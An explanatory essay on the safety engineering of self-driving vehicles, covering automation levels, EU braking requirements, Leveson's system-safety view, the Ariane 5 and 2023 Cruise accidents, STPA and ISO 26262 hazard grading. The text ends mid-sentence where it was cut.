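# Self-driving software as part of a physical safety-critical system: standards, operating limits and hardware

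## How a self-driving vehicle works, and the basic terms of safety engineering

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle that can steer, accelerate and brake in traffic by itself. The best-known kind is the robotaxi, or driverless taxi, which has carried passengers in limited areas of some cities since 2020. Other kinds carry goods between depots or park themselves in a garage. Engineers call the equipment that does the driving an automated driving system (ADS). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European approval rules for such vehicles. It defines an ADS as the hardware and software that together can do all of the driving within stated operating conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD).

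In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer will have to demonstrate that its system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver. It is hard to define "unreasonable risk" and to demonstrate its absence, and discussing either problem requires some terms from driving software and safety engineering.

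### From the kerb to the brakes

A self-driving car is travelling at 50 km/h on a city street when a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead. In the classical design, the car responds in a fixed sequence: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

Sensing depends mostly on hardware. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a review of driving-software design, lists the usual equipment: cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), ultrasonic sensors, satellite receivers, and instruments that track the car's wheel turns, acceleration and rotation. Light from a pedestrian has to pass through a clean lens and land on a working chip, and a little software then turns the signal into images and distance points. The car also has to determine its own position. *EvoEye* (2026), a paper on monitoring driving software as it runs, describes a separate module for this, called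 localization, which combines satellite, inertial and lidar data.

Perception software turns the images and points into a list of objects with positions and speeds. One object might be a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, moving left at walking pace. Prediction software forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, which in this example puts the pedestrian in the car's lane. Planning software then picks a path and a speed. Here the car brakes hard to a stop in its lane, because swerving would put it in front of oncoming traffic. All this software runs on a physical computer that needs power and cooling. If perception, prediction and planning share one computer, a failed power supply stops all three at once.

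Control software converts the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The remaining steps are mechanical. When the car brakes, an actuator builds up pressure, the pads grip the discs, and the tyres push against the road.

The European rules put numbers on this last stretch. For a pedestrian entering the lane, the European Commission assumes that the vehicle needs 0.1 seconds to initiate emergency braking and another 0.3 seconds to reach full braking, which it sets at 6 metres per second squared. The shortest time to collision at which the car must still avoid the pedestrian is then

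t = 0.1 + 0.3/2 + v/(2 × 6)

where v is the car's speed in metres per second. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) this gives 1.41 seconds, or just under 20 metres of road. About 1.4 metres go by before the brakes begin to act, the build-up of pressure costs roughly 2 more, and full braking takes the remaining 16. No improvement in perception shortens those 16 metres. The rule also applies only if the pedestrian was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before entering the lane, during which the car covers another 10 metres.

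The Commission requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian until late, the vehicle need only cut its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact. The law therefore already allows for some collisions that no braking system could prevent.

Some vehicles use an end-to-end design, in which a single model, rather than separate modules, turns sensor data into a path or driving commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of these designs, traces them to mismatches between modules. For example, a perception module can score well on detection measures that are only weakly related to planning, and a prediction module can produce forecasts that are of no use to the planner. The advantage of a modular design is that engineers can find a bug in one part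 and replace only that part. Both designs have a lens, a computer and brakes, and the sequence from sensing to braking is still a useful guide to where things can go wrong.

### What a machine-learned component is

A programmer can write a rule that applies the brakes when an object is closer than a set distance for a given speed, but nobody knows how to write a comparable rule for recognising a pedestrian. A computer receives an image as a grid of numbers, and the numbers for a man in a raincoat at dusk have little in common with those for a child half hidden by a van.

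Engineers therefore use machine learning. They collect a large set of images, and people draw a box around each pedestrian and label it. A training program then adjusts the numerical settings of a model, often many millions of them, until the model's output matches the labels closely enough. The trained model detects pedestrians using settings derived from these examples, and it contains no code about coats, legs or children.

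In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, conclude that the training data serve as the system's specification. Nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and lidar scan, so the specification always has gaps. Engineers have to assume that an input between two training examples will produce an output between the two correct answers. That assumption often holds, but it isn't guaranteed.

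The National Academies also list the ways such a component can fail. The picture may be ambiguous because the object is far away or the light is poor. The training images may leave out some driving conditions. Training tends to favour common cases over rare ones, and the people who drew the boxes made mistakes. A model can also rely on the wrong feature of an image. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, and a pedestrian detector could similarly rely on the zebra crossing under a person's feet. The National Academies conclude that perception built with machine learning will never be perfect and that the design of the whole system has to allow for this, and most safety engineering for self-driving vehicles follows from that conclusion.

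### The driving task and the levels of automation

The standard vocabulary comes from J3016, a document from the engineering society SAE International that regulators around the world draw on. Its central term is the dynamic driving task, which covers everything a driver does in real time: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and route. In the original European text, operational functions such as correcting the steering take milliseconds, and tactical functions such as changing lanes take seconds. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) removed these time scales and describes each function by what it does.

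Object and event detection and response (OEDR) is one part of the driving task. In the street example, it covers noticing the pedestrian, recognising them as a person rather than a shadow, preparing to brake, and braking.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current edition of J3016, defines six levels of driving automation, which differ in how they divide driving tasks between the human and the system.

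| Level | SAE name | Who watches the road and responds | Who acts if the system cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Human, with help on steering or speed | Human |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Human, with help on steering and speed | Human |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | Human, when prompted |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System |
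| 5 | Full driving automation | System, wherever the trip leads | System |

The important division is between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 system can hold the lane, keep its distance and stop for a pedestrian, but the human must watch the road the whole time. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, gives a simple test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". An earlier edition of J3016, SAE International (2016), explains the division in terms of OEDR, which is limited at Level 2 and complete from Level 3 upwards. UNECE (2024), the UN commission under which countries agree vehicle rules, also treats Level 2 systems as driver support and lets only an ADS, at Levels 3 to 5, release the driver from the driving task. Regulators commonly call Level 2 systems "driver assistance" too, although SAE uses that name only for Level 1.

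An automation level applies to the feature that is switched on, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 4 in a car park. The level depends on the role the designers gave the human, even if the human does not perform it, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it intervenes only briefly and does not change who is driving. A higher level does not mean better driving. A Level 2 system might stop correctly for a thousand pedestrians in a row, but it would still be Level 2 because the human remains responsible.

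### When the vehicle cannot continue

Suppose a stone breaks the car's forward camera a minute before the pedestrian appears. J3016 calls the response to such an event the fallback. Either a person takes over the driving, or the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Level 3 designs rely on a human to perform the fallback, while at Levels 4 and 5 the ADS must perform it without human help.

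Whether a stop is good enough depends on the circumstances. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives the examples of a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault, which might pull over to the hard shoulder and brake gently, and a slow urban shuttle that has lost its forward lidar, which might stop where it is. Under the European rules, the vehicle must stop in the safest possible place and should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, unless the failure is severe.

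Whether a stop in a live traffic lane counts as "minimal risk" is disputed. An essay published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) discusses some cases. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car cannot reach the shoulder, and stopping in the lane is the best any driver could do. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car could still physically reach the shoulder, but the ADS can no longer tell whether the way is clear. The essay argues that the ADS has failed in the deer case, even if stopping in the lane is its best remaining option. Otherwise, "minimal risk" would mean whatever stop a given system can manage, every system that can stop would qualify as Level 4, and Level 3 would disappear.

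That seems logically right, but in practice it requires a line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle, which the essay concedes is hard to draw. For example, it is unclear whether a brake actuator is part of the ADS, and whether the answer changes if an ordinary car has the same part. UN drafters have not yet settled the matter. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a guidance proposal that calls for a full stop with the parking brake on. The proposal lists stopping in lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot as possible end states.

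### Harm, hazard, risk and the rest

Safety engineers use a handful of everyday words in narrow senses.

Harm is the injury or death, here the pedestrian's. A hazard is a state of the vehicle that can lead to harm in some circumstances, such as being unable to brake when necessary. A car that can't brake on an empty road at night is in a hazardous state even if nobody gets hurt. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so the same loss of braking carries far less risk at 10 km/h in a car park than at 60 km/h outside a school. Under European law, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle doing comparable work in comparable conditions. The European Commission suggests an indicative criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation for bringing self-driving vehicles to market.

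A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure occurs when a part stops doing what its designers intended. A cracked solder joint in the camera is a fault, and it may exist for months before it causes a failure. When vibration opens the crack and the images stop, the camera has failed. The car is now moving without forward vision, which is a hazard, and if a pedestrian steps out, harm may follow. Engineers can interrupt this sequence at several points, with a better joint, a second camera, or a monitor that stops the car when the camera fails.

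A self-driving car can also cause harm without any malfunction. For example, low sun shining into a working camera can make the detector miss a pedestrian, and the car drives on as designed. Functional safety, as the term is used in the automotive standard ISO 26262, covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. Harm without a malfunction needs a different kind of analysis, which is important for machine-learned perception.

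The National Academies define verification as checking that engineers built the system correctly, and validation as checking that they built the right system. Measuring on a test track that the brakes reach full force within 0.3 seconds is verification, and so is showing that the car avoids a dummy crossing at 5 km/h. Validation means checking whether a car that meets those requirements protects people on the streets where it will drive. It may not protect them near a school, where children can run into the road faster than the dummy moved. Assurance is the overall work of justifying, with evidence and argument, the claim that the system is acceptably safe. Engineers often present this justification in a document called a safety case.

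### An AI product or a dangerous machine

A self-driving vehicle can be seen as an AI product whose quality is the quality of its models. An engineer who takes this view first checks how the models score: what share of pedestrians the detector finds in images not used in training, and how closely the planned path matches that of a good human driver. If the scores are too low, the engineer gathers more data or builds a better model. There is a serious case for starting with the models, because even perfect brakes are of no use if the model mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), a paper on assuring autonomous systems, identifies the most fundamental challenge as the transfer of decisions from people to a machine, which fills in details that nobody specified.

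The other way is to see the car as a heavy machine that can kill, with software as one of its parts. An engineer with this view starts from the harm and works backwards, asking how far ahead the car must detect a pedestrian in order to stop, whether its sensors can do so in fog or against a low sun, and what the car does when one of them breaks.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter about Tesla's Level 2 system, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA asked the company for the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked what each piece of hardware does and how much time passes between recognising poor visibility and warning the driver. An average over a set of test images does not provide this information. A detector can find nearly every pedestrian in the test set and still not detect a pedestrian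 with the sun behind her until she is 15 metres away, when the car needs to detect her at 20.

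## Why safety belongs to the whole vehicle and not to its software

The view of a self-driving car as a dangerous machine draws heavily on the work of Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on software in safety-critical systems for nearly 40 years. In *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, Leveson (2020) argues that nobody can show anything about safety by examining software on its own. If she is right, neither good scores for a car's detector and planner nor a code review that finds no flaws can show that the car is safe.

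### Leveson's argument

Injuring someone usually takes energy, and a two-tonne car at 50 km/h carries about 190 kilojoules of it. Software carries none, and its output can hurt someone only after an actuator turns it into brake pressure or a steering angle.

The same signal can also be safe or dangerous depending on the machine that receives it and the machine's surroundings. Full braking can protect a pedestrian ahead but endanger a motorcyclist close behind. Even stopping and staying put can do harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes robotaxis in San Francisco that obstructed emergency crews, sometimes by immobilising themselves to avoid a crash. The code is the same whether or not the stopped car blocks a fire engine. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system and cannot be judged by examining the software alone.

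The premise about energy includes the word "usually" because harm can also occur without physical energy. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), which applies Leveson's ideas to AI, discusses one such case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Authorities used a risk-classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and many had to sell their homes. The premise does hold for cars.

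The final step is more doubtful, because "nothing about safety" is too strong if it means nothing useful. An engineer can prove from the code alone that a controller never commands more than a certain steering angle at a given measured speed. With the added assumptions that the speed reading is right and the tyres grip, that proof supports a claim about safety. Examining software alone can therefore produce conditional statements, and whether the car is safe depends on whether the conditions hold on the road. This weaker conclusion is enough for most of Leveson's argument.

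### The controller's model of the world

Leveson describes such systems as control loops. A controller, either a person or a computer, holds a model of the process it controls. In a self-driving car, the model includes a list of nearby objects and the car's position and speed. The controller compares this model with its goals and sends commands to actuators, which change the physical process. Sensors then measure the new state, and the controller updates its model.

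In her account, unsafe commands most often occur because the model doesn't match the world. The command would be right if the model were accurate. For example, a driver who hasn't seen a pedestrian and keeps going is doing what would be sensible on an empty road.

The Mars Polar Lander, for example, was lost in 1999 even though every component performed as designed, as *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) stresses. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that the spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs registered a landing. Unfolding the legs shook those sensors and produced a false landing signal. Engineers expected the legs to do this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface, and the spacecraft hit the ground at 80 km/h (Thomas, 2024).

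Thomas also lists four conditions that any controller must meet. It must have suitable goals, be able to affect the process, be able to find out its state, and contain a model of it. Better software can improve the goals and the model, but affecting the process and finding out its state depend largely on hardware.

### Reliability, safety and Ariane 5

Reliability means that a part keeps doing what its specification requires. Leveson distinguishes this from safety with the example of a gun, which can be equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall but is safe to fire only in the desert. A system can also be unreliable without being unsafe. For example, a robotaxi that fails to leave its depot every other morning is unreliable, but that failure doesn't injure anyone. As Dobbe summarises it, high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

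Leveson's main software example is the European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up about 40 seconds into its maiden flight on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket's guidance unit ran practically the same software as the unit on Ariane 4, where no such failure had occurred. The software included a routine that aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. The routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because on Ariane 4 this had allowed the countdown to restart quickly after a late hold.

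The routine calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. The number could not reach that limit on Ariane 4's trajectory. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, so the number overflowed and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup unit, which had identical hardware and software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and fully deflected the nozzles to correct a deviation that did not exist.

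Engineers had considered this kind of overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that those three had physical limits or wide margins. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit against it.

So Leveson is right that the same software was safe in one rocket and not in the other. But the official verdict is less one-sided than her use of it suggests. The Board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors in the software". The European Space Agency's summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), blames shortcomings in the "system approach" to the software but does not fault the system architecture. A careful reader could have spotted the unprotected conversion in the code without knowing anything about rockets, but would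 have needed to know the trajectory to tell whether it mattered.

### Four meanings of "safety cannot be fully expressed in software"

Leveson's position is easily reduced to the slogan that safety cannot be fully expressed in software. That slogan can mean at least four things, some much more useful than others.

The claim that safety belongs to the whole vehicle and not to its software may mean only that software by itself harms no one. This is true for vehicles but nearly trivial, and it is no reason to leave the software unassessed. Driving tests assess drivers, even though a driver can't run anyone over without a car.

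A better version is that safety functions need working hardware. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery malfunction in 2013, after which a control system should have opened valves to carry smoke out of the plane. The malfunction had also shut down the unit that powered the control system, so the valves could not move. Likewise, even a perfect software routine for pulling a car over is useless without electrical power, steering and brakes. This is probably the most important of the four meanings for vehicle design.

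The slogan can also mean that no program recovers information that no sensor captured. Information theory has an exact form of this, the data processing inequality. Let X be the state of the street, Y the sensor data, and Z whatever a program computes from Y alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing can lose information about the street but can't add any. Koopman and Widen make the practical point that some radar pulses never return and some objects are always out of view, so every car drives on an incomplete model. But a program has more to work with than the latest sensor data. It can keep a child in its model after she walks behind a van, and it can allow for a child it has never detected. It can't know whether she is there, so the sensible response is to slow down. The claim is therefore true, but it leaves a lot for software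 to do.

Finally, a program cannot guarantee that the computer it runs on is working. A self-test runs on the processor it is testing, so one fault can corrupt both the calculation and the check, and a computer without power cannot report anything. Self-tests do catch many faults, but engineers need a check on separate hardware for the rest. Separate hardware does not protect against a software fault that both computers share. Ariane 5's two guidance computers were separate and had no hardware faults, but both stopped because they ran the same program.

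### Three objections

Leveson writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. Of the hundreds she has examined, none came from a faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. Writing requirements is part of making software, but she argues that nobody can tell from the software whether a requirement is right. The lander's programmers needed to know how the legs behaved, and Ariane's needed to know the trajectory.

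That is convincing for those two cases. But "none in hundreds" may partly reflect how failures are classified, since almost any bug can be redescribed as a requirement that nobody wrote down. Ariane's overflow could be called either one. The distinction is even less clear for machine-learned perception, whose specification is its training data.

A second objection is that formal verification can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, which testing can't do for large systems. Leveson cites an estimate that one aircraft collision-avoidance system has 10^40 possible states, and a proof can in principle cover them all. She replies that such a proof relates one formal model to another, and that no complete formal model of a complex physical system exists. It would have been easy to prove that the Mars lander's software shuts down the engines on receiving a landing signal.

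Still, formal verification deserves more credit than she gives it. An attempt to prove that Ariane's conversion never overflows would either have failed or forced engineers to write down a maximum for the number as an assumption, which they could then have compared with the new trajectory. The Inquiry Board made much the same recommendation, that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the code about such quantities. Engineers can use a proof to list what the rest of the car has to guarantee, even though the proof can't show that the car is safe.

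Software can also compensate for weak hardware by driving slower. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car with short-range sensors may be safe at 25 km/h, and engineers can calculate the permitted speed from the sensing range. But slowing down requires working brakes, the software needs some way to detect that its sensing has become worse, and a very slow car is a hazard on a motorway. The safe speed depends on the lens, the tyres, the road and the program together, which is close to what Leveson means by a system property.

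### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian crossing against the signal and threw her into the next lane. A driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 6 metres with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It reconstructed the second movement as follows.

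1. The collision software used object tracks from just before the impact to work out where the car had been hit. The pedestrian was largely hidden from the lidars, which picked up only a raised leg, and the track placed her beside the car.
2. The software therefore classified a frontal impact as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. A side impact triggered a less severe response, which was to stop in the outermost lane.
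3. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position.
4. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 12 km/h.

The car stopped dragging the pedestrian because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. According to the investigation quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian*, a diagnostic indicated a failed wheel-speed sensor, when the wheel was in fact spinning on the pedestrian's leg. The car therefore stopped because of a second error in its model of what was happening, and Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that it might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

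Much of this closely fits Leveson's account. No component broke. The software's model placed the woman beside the car when she was in front of it and then under it. Pulling out of traffic is a good response to many collisions, but it was terrible here because she was under the car.

Other facts fit this argument less well. A wide-angle camera on the left side had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. Better software on the same hardware could have used this vital information. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the recall covered 950 driverless units, and the remedy was an update to the collision software that would have kept the car stationary.

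Whether the original software was faulty depends partly on what counts as a fault. Exponent found no software fault, while NHTSA describes the recall as addressing a defect in the ADS software. Both can be right if the program did what its designers specified but the specification was bad. The crash supports Leveson's view of how to find a danger, because finding this one took knowledge of lidar blind spots, maps and bodies under cars. It does not show that the solution must be in hardware.

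Whether the car could have avoided the first impact with the pedestrian is also disputed. Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have prevented contact. The car sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact.

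When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car was travelling at 28 km/h and was about 23 metres from the point where it hit her 2.9 seconds later. With the braking figures in the European rules, it needed about 7 metres to stop, so it could have taken a full second to detect the danger and still stopped roughly 8 metres short. A human driver would probably have hit her, since Exponent estimates that people take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Koopman adds that the car had sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was crossing its lane, because its prediction model forecast that she would be clear in time.

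All of this relies on material that Cruise paid for. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the published version is heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that it presents the company as favorably as possible, which makes its admissions more credible than its excuses.

### From the control loop to STPA

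If accidents come from inadequate control, engineers can look for possible causes by asking when each command in the control loop would be dangerous. This is the core of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard-analysis method that Leveson developed. Thomas describes four steps. Analysts first state the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, including the people in it. Next they list the ways each command could be unsafe, and finally they work out how each unsafe command could come about.

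A command can be unsafe in four ways. Applied to the Cruise car's command to pull over after a collision, they might look like this:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when safety requires it | After a light scrape, the car stays in a lane of fast traffic |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The car pulls over with a person underneath |
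| The timing is wrong | The car moves before a remote operator has looked at the scene |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The car keeps going after a wheel begins to slip |

For the second row, the last step would be to ask why the model might not include a person who is under the car. Plausible reasons include a lidar blind spot close to the bodywork and a track lost just before impact. An older method that starts from broken parts could easily miss the whole row, because no part has to break.

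STPA also starts from the hazard, a car moving with someone underneath, so the analyst doesn't have to foresee the Nissan's role or any other way the person could get there. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact. Starting from the hazard leads almost directly to Koopman's proposed rule that, after a collision, the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who may be under it.

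This is easy to write down in hindsight, but road experience was unlikely to reveal the problem in time. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would recur once every 10 to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven just over five million.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, at lower cost. They helped create and teach STPA, and they cite presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops as evidence, so the claim needs more independent support than they give.

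STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. Leveson doesn't consider this a weakness, because she thinks probability estimates for software-heavy systems have little to do with reality. But an analysis of a whole car can produce a very long list of unsafe commands, and a manufacturer with a limited budget still has to decide how much work to put into each one.

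## Hazards from faults: how ISO 26262 grades and controls them

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, gives car makers a method for deciding how much work to devote to each hazard caused by a malfunction. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) describes the series as an adaptation of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. ISO 26262 applies to electrical and electronic systems, including their software, in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. Compliance is voluntary, and according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), experts disagree about the standard's exact legal implications.

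Engineers grade a hazard by estimating how bad things could get if the software failed, and the grade determines how hard they must work to prevent that. They don't have to estimate how often the software will fail, which Leveson thinks is close to impossible.

### From a steering function to a list of hazards

Two studies for NHTSA worked through the early steps for lane centering, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) begins with the item definition, which states what the system does, where its boundary lies and what it exchanges with other systems. The lane sensors, control module and driver's switches are inside the boundary, and the steering and brakes are outside it.

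Next comes the hazard analysis and risk assessment. The team took each function and asked what would happen if it were lost, too strong, too weak, intermittent, reversed, unrequested or stuck. For example, if the module reverses its steering calculation, the car turns away from the centre of the lane. ISO 26262 does not prescribe a method for finding hazards, so the team also used STPA, which gave them 48 unsafe control actions. They reduced everything to five hazards:

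- too little steering correction, so that the car leaves its lane
- too much steering correction, with the same result
- unexpected loss of lane centering
- a bad handover between the driver and the system
- interference with other vehicle systems

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Engineers then combine each hazard with the situations in which it could occur. Becker and colleagues used 48 situations, which differed in speed, road type, manoeuvre and whether pedestrians were present. Engineers rate each combination of hazard and situation on three factors.

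| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

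Exposure refers to the driving situation, not the fault. Motorway driving rates E4 because it takes up more than 10% of operating time, even if the steering rarely fails there. Controllability refers to whether people can still avoid the harm. Under the standard's guidance, a hazard is C1 if more than 99% of drivers can avoid the harm, C2 if 90 to 99% can, and C3 if fewer than 90% can. Each scale also has a class 0, for hazards that need no grade.

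ISO 26262 has a table that turns the 36 combinations of these classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The whole table is equivalent to adding up the three class numbers:

| S + E + C | Grade |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM |

QM stands for quality management and means that a manufacturer's ordinary quality process is enough. A hazard that could kill can still be graded QM. For example, S3, E2 and C1 add up to only 6. Becker and colleagues point out that such a hazard is still just as severe, because its low grade reflects only rarity or ease of control. Each hazard takes the highest grade it receives in any situation.

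Suppose a car is doing 110 km/h on a divided highway and lane centering steers too little in a bend, so the car drifts towards a solid obstacle beside the road. The crash could be fatal (S3), and cars spend a lot of time on such roads (E4). A driver who is watching can easily correct the drift by turning the wheel a little further (C1). The sum is 8, which is ASIL B. With the same electronics, road and obstacle but no driver, nobody can correct the drift (C3), so the sum rises to 10 and the hazard becomes ASIL D.

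Becker and colleagues gave this hazard the same two grades. They assigned ASIL B at Level 1 and at Level 2 with an attentive driver, and ASIL D at Levels 3 to 5. They also assigned ASIL D at Level 2 if the design does not keep the driver attentive, because they regarded inattention as foreseeable misuse. Unlike the automation level, the ASIL therefore depends on what drivers can be expected to do. One study they cite found that a disengaged driver takes about 0.7 seconds to steer after an alert, during which a car at 110 km/h travels 21 metres. Others suggest that the driver's attention takes around 10 seconds to return to the road, during which the car travels 306 metres.

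An attentive driver doesn't always lower the grade. Becker and colleagues rated excessive steering correction ASIL D at every level of automation, assuming no limit on how hard the system could turn the wheel.

For Levels 4 and 5, they found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability and chose C3 throughout as the most conservative option. This greatly increases the amount of work, because only 3 of the 12 combinations of severity and exposure are rated QM at C3, compared with 9 at C1. A driverless car can therefore have far more hazards that need an ASIL than a human-driven car with the same parts.

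### The driver hidden in the parts list

Companies that build self-driving systems often start from an existing car, whose brakes and steering already have a safety analysis. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) explains that this analysis relied on a competent human driver, which generally lowered the integrity required of the parts. Without a human driver, the self-driving system has to do everything the analysis expected of the driver. Its developers may not know what that includes, because they may not have access to the analysis.

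*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker et al., 2018), which also covers steering and brakes, rates an unexpected loss of power steering assistance ASIL B. The driver can still turn the wheel through the mechanical link, but with more effort. If the assist motor fails, one acceptable response is to fade out the assistance and show a warning light.

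In a driverless car, that motor may be the only thing steering the wheels. Switching it off, which leaves a human-driven car in a safe state, then means losing the steering. Brewer and colleagues rated that hazard ASIL D, the highest level, for a steer-by-wire system. They conclude that switching off may not be viable unless another system can take over, for instance by braking the wheels on one side to turn the car.

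Other examples from Koopman, Kane and Black are harder to anticipate. Drivers keep control after a tyre blowout, find a path after debris has wrecked the windscreen, and pump the brakes by hand when the anti-lock mechanism times out on a slippery road. If the headlights fail at speed, a driver can stop the car using whatever light is left.

Their main remedy is to obtain or reverse-engineer every controllability assumption behind the base vehicle, and then show that the self-driving system can do what the driver was expected to do. If that isn't possible, they recommend that developers both analyse the vehicle's components for malfunctions that the system must handle and treat defects reported in comparable production cars as credible. Such defects include uncommanded acceleration and a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's actual direction. Even so, developers would struggle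 to know whether the base vehicle can handle its worst malfunctions by itself.

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains controllability as control by the driver, not by the vehicle's electronics. On that reading, the self-driving system can't count as the new driver to justify keeping the old ratings. Brewer and colleagues are a little more permissive and accept that other vehicle systems could improve controllability if they are sufficiently independent. In my example, the choice between these views matters less than it seems, because software that has to rescue the car from a steering failure is itself a safety function. Someone still has to show that it works, so the effort saved on the steering motor goes into the driving computer instead.

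### From safety goals to tests

After grading a hazard, engineers write a safety goal, a top-level requirement that inherits the hazard's ASIL. For the drifting car, the goal is to prevent insufficient steering correction that lets it leave its lane. The goal specifies what the vehicle must achieve, but not which technology to use.

To meet the goal, the functional safety concept then specifies how the system detects faults, which safe state it moves to, and how it warns people. Becker and colleagues derived 47 functional safety requirements from their five goals, plus 26 additional safety requirements. To find out what could violate the goals, they had listed 53 failure modes and 1,005 possible causal factors, including loose connections, electromagnetic interference and errors in the steering algorithm.

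Engineers turn these requirements into technical ones and assign them to hardware and software. For example, a second processor might check the main controller, and a backup supply might provide power until the car reaches its safe state. Hardware also has to meet numerical failure-rate targets at the higher ASILs. Software doesn't wear out, so ISO 26262 relies on a rigorous development process instead.

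In a typical test of the finished system, engineers inject a fault. They might cut a sensor signal while the vehicle is in a bend at a given speed, then check that the system reaches a safe state before the fault can cause a hazard. After verifying that the parts and the integrated system meet their requirements, they validate the safety goals at the vehicle level.

The software part of the standard lists methods and marks how strongly it recommends each one at each ASIL. A manufacturer can use other methods but has to justify them. Test coverage shows how the demands rise. Take a line of code that brakes if an object is close and getting closer:

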